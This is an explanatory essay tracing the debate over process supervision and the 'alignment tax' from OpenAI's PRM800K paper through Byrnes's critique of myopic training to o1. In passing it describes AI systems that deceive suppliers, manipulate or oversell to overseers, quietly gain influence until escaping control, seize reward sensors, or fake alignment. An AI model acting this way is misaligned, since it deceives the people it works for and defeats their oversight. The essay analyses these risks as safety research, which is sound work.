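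OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the tax was negative "at least in the math domain". Lightman and colleagues left that phrase out of the paper's version of the sentence, but added shortly afterwards that nobody knew how far the result would generalise. In his talk, Lightman said only that process supervision might be an example of a negative tax. He then said that supervising steps had worked better than "end-to-end optimization", although the team had not optimised a solution-writing model by either method.

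### Motives and the release of the data

Lightman worked on a team called MathGen, and he described its aim as making language models better at hard reasoning problems. One of its central questions was whether such models could ever solve problems that no person had solved. He raised alignment near the end of his presentation, as one of the things that made the project exciting. Karl Cobbe, a MathGen researcher and another of the paper's four primary authors, told CNBC that OpenAI had not invented process supervision but was helping to push it forward, according to the International Business Times.

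Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, were also authors. In July 2023 they became leaders of a new team for aligning superintelligent AI, to which OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured, according to the commentary *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*. Their involvement makes it harder to dismiss the alignment argument as something a mathematics team added for publicity, but it does not show that safety was the project's main purpose, and coauthors may have had different aims.

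OpenAI's stated reasons for releasing PRM800K varied similarly. Lightman and colleagues wrote in the paper that they hoped the data would encourage alignment research, while the announcement mentioned only "related research". At the Forum, Lightman said he hoped the labels would lead to more work on "how to build powerful PRMs". These aims overlap, since a PRM that catches more mistakes could help someone oversee a model and also help that model score higher.

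OpenAI also published its labelling instructions, its code for grading answers, and the scored solutions behind the main result, so outsiders could recalculate the PRM's and ORM's scores without access to GPT-4. It did not release the reward models, so a group that wanted a PRM still had to train one.

Lightman told the audience that the cost of human labels rises in proportion to their number, and that he was already experimenting with ways to extend the data artificially. The results were inconclusive, partly because a model without special training often accepted obvious mathematical mistakes when asked to check them.

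OpenAI did not discuss in the paper or the announcement whether the method or the data might help others build more capable AI sooner. When Lightman discussed alignment in his talk, he described a different danger, that developers would avoid aligning their models if doing so made the models perform worse.

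## First objections to the "negative alignment tax", summer 2023

When someone posted an excerpt from OpenAI's announcement to LessWrong, three people commented, writing about 115 words in total. They doubted that the work had much to do with alignment, and none of them discussed whether OpenAI should have published the result or released the labels.

One reader, who had seen only the excerpt, wondered how much "alignment washing" (presenting ordinary AI research as safety work) was going on. They asked what an unaligned chain of thought would look like and what alignment could mean for a mathematics problem, but acknowledged that the full paper might explain.

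The labelling rules are a partial answer. PRM800K's labellers judged only the mathematics, so a chain of thought counted as unaligned only if its mathematics was bad. Alignment researchers also worry about reasoning that a model writes to win over an overseer, or that hides how it really reached its answer. A labeller would have given full marks to a flawless proof even if it had nothing to do with how the model found the answer.

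Another reader found OpenAI's arguments for expecting a negative tax compelling, but pointed out that the experiments were about "improving/eliciting capabilities" and were relevant to safety only by analogy. This criticism holds up, since Lightman and colleagues neither checked the chosen solutions for faulty reasoning nor trained a model against the PRM's scores. They got better at choosing among a model's attempts, which "eliciting" describes well.

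The last commenter joked about being "shocked" that better data from more effortful human feedback had produced a better result. The result was less predictable than the commenter implied, since DeepMind's step labels had barely changed the number of right answers. But the commenter was partly right, because OpenAI's smaller experiment suggested that part of the benefit came simply from cleaner labels.

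The serious objection behind the joke is that a developer could have spent the money for step labels on many more problems with known answers. A safer method can still perform better because it supplies more information, but its alignment tax is negative only if it performs better at the same cost, which OpenAI did not show.

### How Karnofsky's version works

Steven Byrnes published a much longer criticism, *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, in July 2023, but it addressed myopic training, the other method called process-based supervision. He described the version he had learned from Holden Karnofsky and argued that it would severely limit the capabilities of powerful AI.

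The method is meant to prevent a particular kind of accident. An AI system does something slightly manipulative, or acquires a little more money or influence than it should, and nobody notices. Because this helps with the task, training makes the behaviour more likely. Over many rounds the system gets bolder and better at hiding what it does, until it can escape control. Karnofsky's procedure breaks this cycle as follows:

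1. The system thinks in isolation. It cannot send anything to the internet or talk to people, though it may consult a saved copy of the web.
2. It proposes an action in the outside world. This could be advice to a person, or something a simple program could carry out, such as sending a particular email.
3. In a small fraction of cases, the developers pause before anyone acts on the proposal, and an overseer judges how sensible it looks. The overseer may compare it with other proposals that the system makes from the same starting point.
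4. The developers use that judgement to adjust only the thinking that led to this proposal. They treat everything the system did earlier as fixed.
5. If the action goes ahead, the system starts thinking about the next one. The developers never use the consequences as a training signal.

In a simple form of outcome-based training, an action in a project of n steps gets credit for everything that follows it:

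credit for step t = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

Each r is a result that someone measures in the world. In myopic training, the sum disappears:

credit for step t = the overseer's score for proposal t, before anyone acts on it

Suppose a system is trying to make cheaper laser sensors for cars, and it emails a supplier, falsely promising a huge order. Three steps later, the supplier cuts its price. Outcome-based training rewards the email for the saving, so the system becomes more likely to lie. In myopic training, the reward for the email depends only on the overseer's judgment of it beforehand. An overseer who doesn't know the promise is false might approve the email, but the system still gets no extra reward when the lie lowers the price.

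Byrnes agreed that this solves the problem it is meant to solve, but noted that it also trains the system to make its proposals look better than they are. Its explanations might gradually become manipulative, and false wherever the overseer could not check them. He accepted Karnofsky's argument that a habit of overselling proposals is much less dangerous than a habit of seizing power.

Byrnes was less happy with the name "process-based", which had at first struck him as "almost a shell game" because each proposal is itself the outcome of thinking that nobody sees. The same complaint applies to step labels, because a person who approves a line of algebra is grading the product of a hidden computation. But a model has much less room to plan between two lines of algebra than in five hours of private brainstorming. Byrnes was open to the idea that short bursts of hidden thinking might be safe,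 but he doubted that an AI limited to them could do much that was useful.

### Why Byrnes expected a huge tax

To estimate the tax, Byrnes imagined two companies, one that had to use myopic training and one that could do whatever made its AI most powerful. He expected the difference between their AIs to be very large and possibly infinite, in which case the first company's AI could not do anything significant.

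Byrnes reasoned that such a system would be motivated only to make its next proposal look good to the overseer, not to make the project succeed. Even a lazy employee knows that there will be a meeting with the boss next week, but Byrnes compared the AI to someone who believes, each time they finish an email, that the world is about to end and that their boss will then judge the email at the gates of heaven. Because only the overseer wants the project to succeed, the overseer has to direct the work entirely through audits.

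That is hard for someone who has not done the work. In one of his examples, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a supplier what temperature it uses to temper the steel in its bolts. This might be an excellent question, but an overseer could not tell without knowing a great deal about the design so far. The overseer would have to pick the one useful proposal from a thousand or a million similar ones, not just recognise a good one when someone explains it, and might have to redo much of the project to do so.

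Requests for information are harder still to judge. Byrnes imagined the AI asking to buy a laser safety standard for $225, saying it was unsure of the rules. The AI might already know them and be asking because the request looks responsible. The overseer can only check whether a person would be unsure, so training would favour questions that seem likely to clear up the AI's confusion over questions that actually do.

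An AI trained this way also can't act on good reasons that people fail to grasp. In one game, the 37th move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, looked wrong to experts but turned out to be very strong. An overseer judging it in advance would probably have marked it down. Byrnes thought that slow, careful audits with help from other AI systems would reduce this loss but not remove it.

His argument assumed an AI that learns roughly as a brain does, with one part choosing actions while another learns to predict how well they will turn out. He told readers who expected something more like AutoGPT, a program that strings together calls to a language model, to consider skipping his evaluation and forming their own. He also worried that he had missed good replies by not looking hard enough. He wrote that the tax "might be zero or negative right now", because the AI of 2023 was not very good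 at working things out or learning from its mistakes.

The assumption about how the AI learns matters most for the aeroplane example. A language model first learns from a vast amount of text by people who were trying to get things done, so it tends to suggest sensible next steps before anyone audits it. Its overseer would rarely have to find one useful question among a million useless ones. Byrnes similarly granted, about safety, that an AI trained almost entirely by imitating human text would plan only in ways typical of people, but he was highly sceptical that such training could produce AI capable of transforming the world. A language model gets closer to the system he had in mind as more of its ability comes from reinforcement learning.

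Karnofsky was more hopeful about both the method's alignment tax and its safety. In a passage Byrnes quotes, Karnofsky agreed that an AI might still pick up the wrong goal in training and plan ahead to achieve it, but he thought this "noticeably less likely" than trouble from rewarding unintended results. Byrnes understood Karnofsky to think that preventing such rewards would be substantial progress and might be enough.

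Byrnes disagreed, arguing that an AI that wants approval has to predict what the overseer expects to happen next, so it has to think about the future too. It might come to want things in that future. As long as those desires led to proposals the overseer liked, training would strengthen them. The conflict between the AI's desires and the overseer's would appear only in a situation unlike any in training, when it might be too late to correct. On this view, a developer could accept the whole alignment tax and still face the hardest part of the problem.

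### Does a supervisor have to understand everything?

Shortly before Byrnes published his post, he had a brief exchange about the tax with the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. It arose from a discussion of OpenAI's new team for aligning superintelligent AI, in which Christiano described a choice between two risks. If people judge an AI's proposals in advance, the AI may lose to its competitors, because it will learn things about the consequences that its overseers don't know. If people judge the results instead, a capable AI might get the most reward by taking over the sensors or computers that record the reward.

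Christiano did not think either risk was large yet. He considered process-based feedback "pretty much competitive in most domains", but thought the gap could grow quickly as AI improved. A big gap would also be a warning, because it would mean the AI understood things about the world that its overseers did not.

Mowshowitz replied that requiring the supervisor to understand everything would be a huge tax unless the supervisor was as capable as the system. But he found it somewhat comforting that people already face such a tax when they supervise one another. He thought many of the most capable people plausibly lose most of their potential output to it, and that society often accepts this because the alternative seems worse.

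Byrnes answered that this comparison made the method sound too normal, because he had never heard of a manager and employee working that way. Another commenter suggested that the method could be like checking solutions on a math test, where the AI would only have to justify how it got its answer.

That describes OpenAI's step labels well, and it helps explain how the alignment tax can be negative in mathematics but huge for superhuman work. The labeller who rejected the claim that 200,000 equals 2⁵ × 10⁴ needed to read only that line, but nobody could judge the question about the aeroplane bolts so easily. OpenAI's labellers also had the correct final answer, whereas Byrnes was asking about an AI that works in a field with no answer key and understands its project better than its overseer does.

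OpenAI and Byrnes also compared the safer method with different alternatives. OpenAI compared its PRM with an ORM that did the same job, choosing among finished solutions. Byrnes compared myopic training with anything a competitor might do to build the most powerful AI possible, including training directly on results. The May paper is therefore not evidence against his prediction, and his argument gives no reason to doubt that step labels helped with competition problems. Many tasks, such as a long proof that few people can follow, fall between these cases. For those, much depends on how long a competent person would need to check each step.

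### What Leike said about the tax

Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, discussed the result in July 2023 with Filan (2023), in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Leike wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research, and thought it would not need long-term goals if people split the research into small tasks and combined the results. He offered the mathematics paper as an example. He said feedback on every step had proved "much more effective" because it was more detailed. But he thought it was "very unclear" whether it could compete in the long run with end-to-end reinforcement learning, which trains the whole system on whether it got the right solution.

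This was a large concession, because the tax is measured against the best less safe method, and the team had not tested end-to-end reinforcement learning, an obvious candidate. By Leike's own account, the tax might not stay negative even in mathematics.

Leike also described something close to myopic training. When an AI suggested a research project, people would reward it based on whether the suggestion looked like a good direction, perhaps better than any they could have thought of, without waiting for the project to end. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires the big picture. Leike replied that people could include the broader goals in the AI's instructions. Those instructions would help the AI, but the overseer would still have to recognise a good suggestion without having done the work behind it, which was the difficulty Byrnes raised.

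Leike hoped that judging research is easier than doing it, especially with AI assistance. He cited an OpenAI experiment in which critiques written by a language model helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries. He also mentioned a less encouraging trial, in which people who could not program used AI assistance to look for problems in code and "didn't even know how to ask the right questions". These results suggest that assistance works best for overseers who already know something about the task. Mowshowitz also objected that even if judging is easy 99% of the time, a deceptive AI would cause trouble in the other 1%.

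Leike was also prepared to pay a high tax. An AI that did alignment research inside OpenAI would not have to compete in the market, he told Filan, and the real alternative was to hire more people. Leike, in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, his newsletter, had already tried some numbers in December 2022. Suppose the alignment research for a new AI system needs computing power worth 1% of what the system costs to develop. A tax of 1,000% adds ten times as much again:

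1% + (10 × 1%) = 11% of the development cost

He gave this example in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, where he concluded that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax might be acceptable for such research, whereas a company selling AI might find a 10% tax prohibitive. On his figures, a hundredfold tax would make the alignment research cost slightly more than developing the system. He also warned that the costs would compound if the tax rose with each generation of AI.

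Leike is willing to accept a large tax, but more computing power will not help if overseers cannot steer a long project by approving one step at a time. His argument also applies only to AI that a company keeps for its own research, whereas OpenAI had hoped in May that a negative tax would lead developers in general to adopt process supervision. A company selling a chatbot would not pay ten times as much for a safer method.

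In August, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked Leike about the side effects of alignment research. They discussed RLHF but not process supervision. One listener had asked why Leike's team would do commercially useful alignment work that somebody would pay for anyway. Leike replied that people will prefer to buy the more aligned of two systems, so some of the work would inevitably have commercial value.

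He also answered the charge that RLHF was really capabilities research. Models trained with it seem more capable because they are trying to help, he said, but they are not learning fundamentally new skills. This extra training used less than 2% as much computing power as the original training for GPT-3, and an even smaller share for GPT-4.

The same defence would cover best-of-N selection, which leaves the solution-writing model unchanged. But people who worry about acceleration care about what developers can do with a model, and unlocking an ability can matter as much as adding one. Leike's own favourite evidence for RLHF is that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with it to those of the original GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger. If a little extra training can make up for that much size, at least in users' judgement, then it has a large effect on usable capabilities.

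Leike acknowledged such effects. He told Wiblin that it probably would have been better to release ChatGPT a little later, though he thought the public would have found out how good language models were anyway. He would not promise that his new team's work would leave capabilities unchanged, and said that some of the biggest successes in alignment would have side effects of this kind, which he called "real and unavoidable". He argued that so many people already worked on capabilities that one more would hardly speed up progress, while one more alignment researcher could make a much larger difference. Christiano had defended RLHF on similar grounds. But this argument is about the number of researchers, and a published method can help every laboratory that reads about it, however few people developed it.

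## Whether to share such results: the exchange of July and August 2023

Leike had defended alignment research that also makes AI more useful. On 31 July 2023, Paul Christiano addressed the related question of whether people who fear advanced AI should publish what they learn about its abilities. His post, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), is about testing AI systems, especially language model agents, not OpenAI's mathematics paper. A language model agent is a program, such as AutoGPT, that gives a model a goal and repeatedly calls it to choose and carry out the next step.

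Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, where a team called ARC Evals tested whether AI systems were capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The team asked him to explain his views publicly. He wanted it to share its test tasks, its results and its impressions of what agents did well and badly. If details of how the team built its agents were hard to separate from the results, he would have shared those too, even if they slightly improved on the best existing designs.

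### From testing agents to labelling steps

Some of this reasoning applies to the May paper by Lightman and colleagues, which also published information about capabilities by showing how well a system built on GPT-4 could do hard mathematics. Christiano's estimates of the harm from speeding up AI could in principle apply to any technique. He also thought agents were unusually safe because they work through steps people can understand, which resembles OpenAI's argument for step labels.

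But the May paper also included a training method and a large dataset, PRM800K, which OpenAI could easily have separated from the test results. Christiano strongly discouraged deliberately speeding up the development of agents for the sake of safety, because capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements. Building a better reward model is closer to speeding up agent development than to testing an existing system.

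One reader concluded from the post that it is bad to share techniques for training the underlying model, but good to share test results and ways of getting more out of a finished model without adding hidden reasoning. By that rule, OpenAI did no harm by publishing best-of-N selection with a PRM. Reinforcement learning with the same PRM is harder to classify, because it changes the model and might change how it reasons internally.

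Researchers could also publish some details and withhold others. By 1 August, ARC Evals had described some of its tests of agents built from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude but left out the transcripts and the agents' designs. A commenter worried that AI companies might compete for the best score, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all models. Someone replied that the team had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task.

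This caution made the report harder to evaluate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #23* (2023), was wary of releasing full transcripts, but he complained that the report gave too little detail for anyone to know how much to rely on it. For example, one agent got stuck in a loop, which he thought a programmer could easily detect and interrupt. Without more detail, readers could not tell whether the agents failed because the models were weak or because the testers had not tried hard enough.

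### A day now for half a day later

Christiano based his argument about acceleration on an "overhang", his term for cheap improvements that nobody had made yet. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents mattered a great deal to overall performance, a small extra investment could later make performance jump suddenly. Making some of those improvements early would leave fewer to make when investment increased.

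He guessed that improving agents enough to speed up AI by one day in 2023 would slow it down by half a day later, so powerful AI would arrive half a day sooner. He also guessed that a day would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, because researchers would then have more dangerous failures to study in the laboratory and far more people would be working on them. Governments also seemed to react mainly to what AI could already do.

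If a day in 2023 is worth 1, the calculation is:

net value = (share of the day returned × value of a later day) − 1

With Christiano's guesses, the two sides cancel:

(0.5 × 2) − 1 = 0

Christiano was sympathetic to estimates of the returned share from 0 to 0.9. He also thought a later day might often be worth much more than two earlier ones, so the table's last column uses a value of 4, which is not his figure.

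| Share of the day returned | Net value if a later day is worth 2 | Net value if a later day is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.75 | +0.5 | +2 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If a later day is worth twice as much as a day now, acceleration does more good than harm only when more than half of each lost day is regained later. Christiano's best guess is exactly half, the break-even point, which may be why he wavers in the post. He says that losing a day now and getting half a day back would probably be a good trade, but in the next sentence he says that increasing investment is harmful, though much less so than people might expect. He was firmer about the past. He thought the world would have been safer if humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, because later progress would have been slower and more expensive.

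The returned share can also be negative. Christiano pointed out in a footnote that it must average zero across everything that drives AI progress, because speeding up all of it by a day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. Neglected areas have a positive share because they have more room to grow later, while heavily funded ones have a negative share. He put software above zero and computer chips well below it. If a chip improvement had a share of −0.5, the net value of the lost day would be −2.

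Step labels are a software technique, and few groups had invested in them by 2023, so this reasoning implies that some of the time lost to them would come back, but Christiano gave no figure. His argument also works only if a technique uses up easy improvements that others would have made later. A technique that opens up a new line of research could attract money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, in which case little or none of the lost time would come back.

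Critics doubted that faster progress now would mean slower progress later, even in the cases Christiano had in mind. Mowshowitz thought the overhang was only a modest consideration, because buying up chips faster encourages manufacturers to make more and better ones. A commenter thought that practice in building agents now would make people quicker at building powerful ones later. Christiano had heard the argument that early acceleration builds momentum, but he had not seen anyone work it out, and he thought the previous ten years of AI suggested the opposite.

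Another commenter noted that the calculation assumes people will be alive to use the time gained later. If the next large advance in AI caused the catastrophe, a day gained afterwards would be worth nothing. The commenter thought this was unlikely but not negligible, and said the post had otherwise moved them slightly toward Christiano's view.

### Benefits five to ten times the cost

Christiano thought the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were much larger than the harm from acceleration. His "wild guess" was that they were five to ten times as large. On that guess, sharing would be worthwhile even if he had underestimated the harm by a factor of four.

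Most of the benefit would come from preventing surprises. A company that underestimates its model may not protect it from theft, or may wrongly assume that the model cannot tell a test from real use. Politicians are also more likely to act if they know what AI can do. Christiano thought a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

He expected sharing the results to do little harm because the people advancing AI fastest had the least to learn from them. They used language models every day and already had a good sense of what the models could do, whereas officials and outside scientists depended on published tests. Companies were also running short of chips and trained researchers, so more enthusiasm would not speed up AI development in proportion.

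Neither half of this estimate fits OpenAI's paper very well. An engineer at a competing company could learn a lot about GPT-4 by using it, but not whether step labels produce a better reward model than answer labels. That finding was useful to the same people who Christiano thought would gain least from test results. Officials also could not learn from the labels how dangerous AI was. Someone could accept his ratio for evaluations and still think that publishing a training method did more harm than good.

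Nate Soares was more worried about openness. He argued that there were reasons to keep even interpretability research (research into what happens inside a model) private, because understanding a system can show people how to improve it. He left open whether those reasons were strong enough to justify doing so. He would have been enthusiastic about a network of researchers across organisations who studied modern AI and agreed not to let their insights advance its capabilities.

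A survey soon afterwards suggested that Christiano's view of evaluations was common among people who worked on AI risk. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who is married to Christiano, wanted to fund better measurements of what language models could do in the real world. She expected this to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits were greater. Her survey, which closed in September, went to 47 senior people in the field, and 30 answered. Twenty-five were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. Cotra chose whom to ask, and some people may have held back criticism because the survey was not anonymous and she had a lot of influence over funding in the field.

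Jonathan Uesato, who had led DeepMind's comparison of process and outcome supervision, was among those with a positive view. Soares was one of the four who had no idea. He thought nobody had a workable plan for what to do if they discovered that AI had become dangerous, so better measurements might achieve little. This objection bears directly on Christiano's estimate, because most of the benefit he expected depends on companies and governments acting on what they learn.

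Habryka leaned positive, but he distinguished between measuring models and improving them. He would have opposed spending $5 million to train an advanced language model on many game environments, but training runs costing less than $1 million seemed fine to him. By that standard, someone who approved of the survey's proposal might or might not have approved of collecting step labels to make a model better at mathematics.

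### Ideas that several people find

Christiano also doubted that anyone could have held back the main ideas for making language models more useful. People outside OpenAI independently discovered chain of thought several times within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. Similarly, several groups had developed AutoGPT-style tools, which became popular before they worked well. Christiano expected the tedious work of adapting models to particular products would usually matter more than general ideas like these.

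His example also shows that people can discover an idea before it spreads. By his own account, chain of thought did not catch on widely at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well. So even after several people have had an idea, a prominent publication could speed up its spread by persuading others that it is worth their time.

Ought and DeepMind had both published on process supervision before OpenAI did, so the idea would have been hard to suppress. But OpenAI's paper gave companies a stronger reason to pay for step labels, and Christiano's examples don't show how soon another laboratory would have run a similar experiment.

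One commenter thought the discussion should start from what others would have tried anyway. Their example was ChaosGPT, a version of AutoGPT that someone had given the goal of destroying humanity. If people were going to build such a system as soon as a new model came out, testing one carefully beforehand was clearly an improvement. But building a better ChaosGPT than users would have built, or building it much sooner, was probably a bad idea. The commenter admitted that nobody knows in advance which experiments others will try.

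They also warned about companies that all do something risky because each expects the others to. They did not think this warning applied to ChaosGPT, which some hobbyist would have built whatever the companies did. The warning applies better to PRM800K, because few organisations in 2023 had both a model like GPT-4 and the money to have people grade a million steps. The "someone else" who would have done it anyway may have been one of a handful of competitors, whose plans depended partly on what OpenAI published.

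### Would models keep reasoning in steps people understand?

Christiano's second reason for worrying less about agents was that he thought they were a relatively safe way to build powerful AI. A language model picks each step by predicting what a person would think sensible, and he thought it would avoid plans people would find unacceptable. Developers could also reach a given level of ability with a weaker model if they built a better agent around it. He expected weaker models to carry less risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because it is hiding a different goal. Another participant pointed to their own co-written essay, *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, which makes a similar case.

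Habryka objected that developers would not keep building agents this way. He said AutoGPT did not really work, and he knew of almost no task where splitting the problem among separate calls to a model worked better than writing a good prompt. When someone mentioned Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft fairly well by writing its own code, he accepted it as a good example. But he thought that if OpenAI wanted to solve such problems, it would probably use a lot of reinforcement learning and only a little of this surrounding machinery.

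He expected end-to-end training in complicated environments to be the fastest route to capable agents, and he thought it would produce systems that are hard to audit or align. He called this approach "among the worst ways AI could develop". Christiano replied that models performed much better when they could think in writing, and that they had learned to do this almost entirely by copying people. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Their forecasts differed as follows.

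| Subject | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end reinforcement learning | Developers would use more of it, and it would make a big difference to performance. | It would make at most a marginal difference, probably smaller than that of RLHF. |
| Chain of thought | It would become less faithful as models improved, and internal reasoning would take over. | Its advantage over immediate answers would grow, though it would become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty. |
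| Splitting a task among separate calls | It rarely helped more than good prompting. | There was a 50% chance that it would help about as much as chain of thought. |
| Models after end-to-end training | The code they wrote for parts of a task would become less readable. | They would still reason in steps that at least looked human. |

Habryka was "not super confident" that end-to-end training would matter so much, and Christiano suspected that part of the argument was about words. Mowshowitz partly agreed with Habryka. He expected agents' strategies to become less human and harder to follow as models did more of their thinking internally, and he thought agents might be a good place to watch for that change. Several of these forecasts could be tested once OpenAI began releasing reasoning models in 2024.

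The disagreement made little difference to whether ARC Evals should publish its results. Habryka still guessed that sharing information about capabilities was good overall. Another commenter pointed out that readers could accept that better understanding was valuable without believing that faster progress on agents was safe. Christiano agreed that either reason was enough to justify publishing.

The choice between the two forecasts matters much more for step labels, because the public learns little about AI's abilities from a training method. The main reason to publish one is the hope that it will lead developers towards reasoning that people can follow. If Christiano was right that end-to-end training would add little, a company that wanted better reasoning would have to improve the written steps, and PRM800K would help it do that. If Habryka was right, the company might learn from OpenAI's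 paper that careful reasoning helps, and then find a way to train for it using only final answers.

### Judging actions instead of building bigger models

Another commenter asked why Christiano wanted reinforcement learning if chain of thought and dividing up tasks were the safe way to make AI more capable. He answered that an AI relying on those methods alone would probably lose to competitors. He proposed using the methods to get better answers and then training the model to produce such answers more directly, a process called distillation.

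A developer can do the distillation by training the model to imitate the better answers, but Christiano thought this would noticeably hurt performance. He preferred what he called process-based reinforcement learning, by which he meant myopic training, not step labels. Before scoring an action, the overseer might read a justification or a debate about it, or talk to AI assistants. Christiano thought this was about as safe as imitation and guessed that it might cut the chance of being hopelessly uncompetitive by 30%, for example from 50% with imitation to 35%.

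He would therefore rather train a smaller model with process-based reinforcement learning than a bigger one by imitation. Both could reach the same level of ability, but the bigger model would get more of it from end-to-end optimisation that nobody understands, which was what worried him. This matters for the debate over the alignment tax because it implies that a developer can use the extra performance from a safer method to train a smaller model without losing ability. But a developer could also keep the bigger model and gain the extra performance, and competition would push it to do so.

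Christiano saw this as a reason to combine technical work with rules. The commenter hoped governments would ban advanced reinforcement learning, but Christiano thought such a ban would leave too many loopholes. A developer could still repeatedly train a model on its own best attempts, much as DeepMind had done for its most outcome-based model in 2022, and end up with a model that exploited its reward. Enforcing the ban would mean monitoring every use of AI as well as every training run. A limit on model size would be easier to enforce, and better methods would make that limit easier to accept.

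He said he would quickly change his mind if there was some sign that process-based reinforcement learning increased the risk of deceptive alignment "at a fixed level of capability". OpenAI's experiment could not provide that evidence because it did not use reinforcement learning. A proper test would compare two equally capable systems, a smaller one trained on an overseer's judgements and a larger one trained by imitation. It would also need a way to detect a model that was only pretending to share its overseer's aims.

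The commenter was not persuaded that a new training objective was safer than a larger model, although they thought neither was particularly likely to cause trouble. They also questioned what it means to score an action before it has consequences. If an overseer consults a large group of people and AI assistants before scoring a plan to launch a product, the plan has already affected their discussion, and the system could learn to propose plans that steer it. The commenter thought confining the system's influence to such discussions would be enough to prevent an existential disaster, but did not know how strict the limits had to be.

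## From the Q* rumours to o1: the framing is revived and contested, November 2023 to December 2024

Habryka and Christiano had disagreed about how developers would train the next generation of models, and in November 2023 a leak from OpenAI gave outsiders some basis for guessing. As the company was reinstating the chief executive its board had just dismissed, Reuters reported that several staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Some employees linked the warning to a project called Q*. One source told Reuters that the new model, given vast computing resources, could solve certain mathematical problems at a grade-school level. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not confirm what the model could do, and a source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter.

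Nobody reported how Q* worked, so people guessed from its name. In reinforcement learning, Q* is the usual symbol for the value of the best action in a given situation, and A* is an algorithm that searches for a route by exploring the most promising branches first. The name therefore suggested that a language model might be proposing several next steps while something else scored them. OpenAI had published a paper on a model that scored reasoning steps only six months earlier, in May, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert made these process reward models central to his guess. Readers on LessWrong also went back to the May paper.

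The guess was sensible, but Lightman and colleagues had used their PRM only to rank finished solutions, not to search for the next step. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI now called the project Strawberry. A source compared it to the Self-Taught Reasoner, a 2022 method in which a model trains on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning leads to the right answer. This is outcome supervision, close to the most outcome-based method in DeepMind's comparison, so the one reported detail about training was evidence against the use of step labels.

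OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Within a week, o1 was cited as evidence in a new argument for the negative alignment tax.

### The argument from incentives

That month AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, published *The case for a negative alignment tax* on LessWrong. The team thought that the money behind AI would keep pushing developers to build more powerful systems, and that no realistic plan could ignore this. Such a developer has no reason to refuse a safety technique that costs nothing, but has a reason to want it only if it also improves the product.

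In LessWrong's reference entry, the best case is an alignment tax of zero. AE Studio proposed a better case, in which a technique eliminates extinction risk and improves capabilities so much that nobody could compete without it. OpenAI had hoped in 2023 that process supervision would spread through self-interest. AE Studio wanted researchers and startup founders to look for more techniques like that.

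The team did not, however, think any existing technique was good enough to justify pressing ahead with capabilities, and it called the practice of passing off capability gains as safety "a real and important ongoing concern". It also accepted that even if a better technique let a company build both a safer system and a more capable one, the company would still have to choose between them.

AE Studio had been prompted partly by its own survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% somewhat or strongly disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research were mutually exclusive. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be considerably more hostile to capabilities work than they were.

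These answers show that few people in the field wanted a blanket ban, but that position is easy to reject. Almost any useful research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, so even Soares, who was willing to give up a lot to avoid losing a few months, might have disagreed with the first statement. A researcher could also disagree with both statements and still think OpenAI should have kept PRM800K private. The respondents were also mostly judging the kind of work they were paid to do.

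The essay offered three groups of examples. The first was RLHF. Every leading laboratory had adopted it, mainly, AE Studio thought, because it made models more useful. The team cited a 2022 Anthropic paper, which found that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability when trained this way, while larger ones gained. The second was speculative. If researchers could build something like human empathy into an AI system, it might be both safer and better at working with people. The third was process supervision. The team called o1 the "strongest evidence to date" that rewarding each step of a chain of thought improves both capabilities and alignment, and cited a fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules.

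### What OpenAI had disclosed about o1

One commenter correctly replied that o1's public documentation neither confirmed nor denied the use of process supervision, but the essay still makes the claim.

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, attributed the model's reasoning to a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm. OpenAI wrote that the model learned through this training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first was failing. This description doesn't specify what earned a reward. A model could learn to correct its mistakes because someone graded its steps, or because corrected solutions more often ended in the right answer.

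OpenAI (2024) also published a system card, a report on the new models' safety tests. It describes the training in equally general terms, and its 40 references do not include the May 2023 paper. OpenAI thanks Jonathan Uesato in the acknowledgements. He had led DeepMind's comparison and had since joined and left OpenAI. This shows that someone with experience of step labels had contributed to the project or its safety work, but not that anyone used such labels.

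The announcement's closest parallel to the 2023 experiment is its set of results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest with 15 questions. With one attempt at each question, o1 averaged 11.1 correct answers. The average rose to 12.5 when the most common of 64 answers was used, and to 13.9 when "a learned scoring function" chose among 1,000. Using a scoring function this way is best-of-N selection, but OpenAI did not say whether the function scored steps or whole solutions. The selection also happened after training, so it cannot explain how o1 became so good at a single attempt. On MATH, o1 solved 94.8% of problems with one attempt each, whereas the 2023 system needed 1,860 attempts per problem and a PRM to reach 78.2%.

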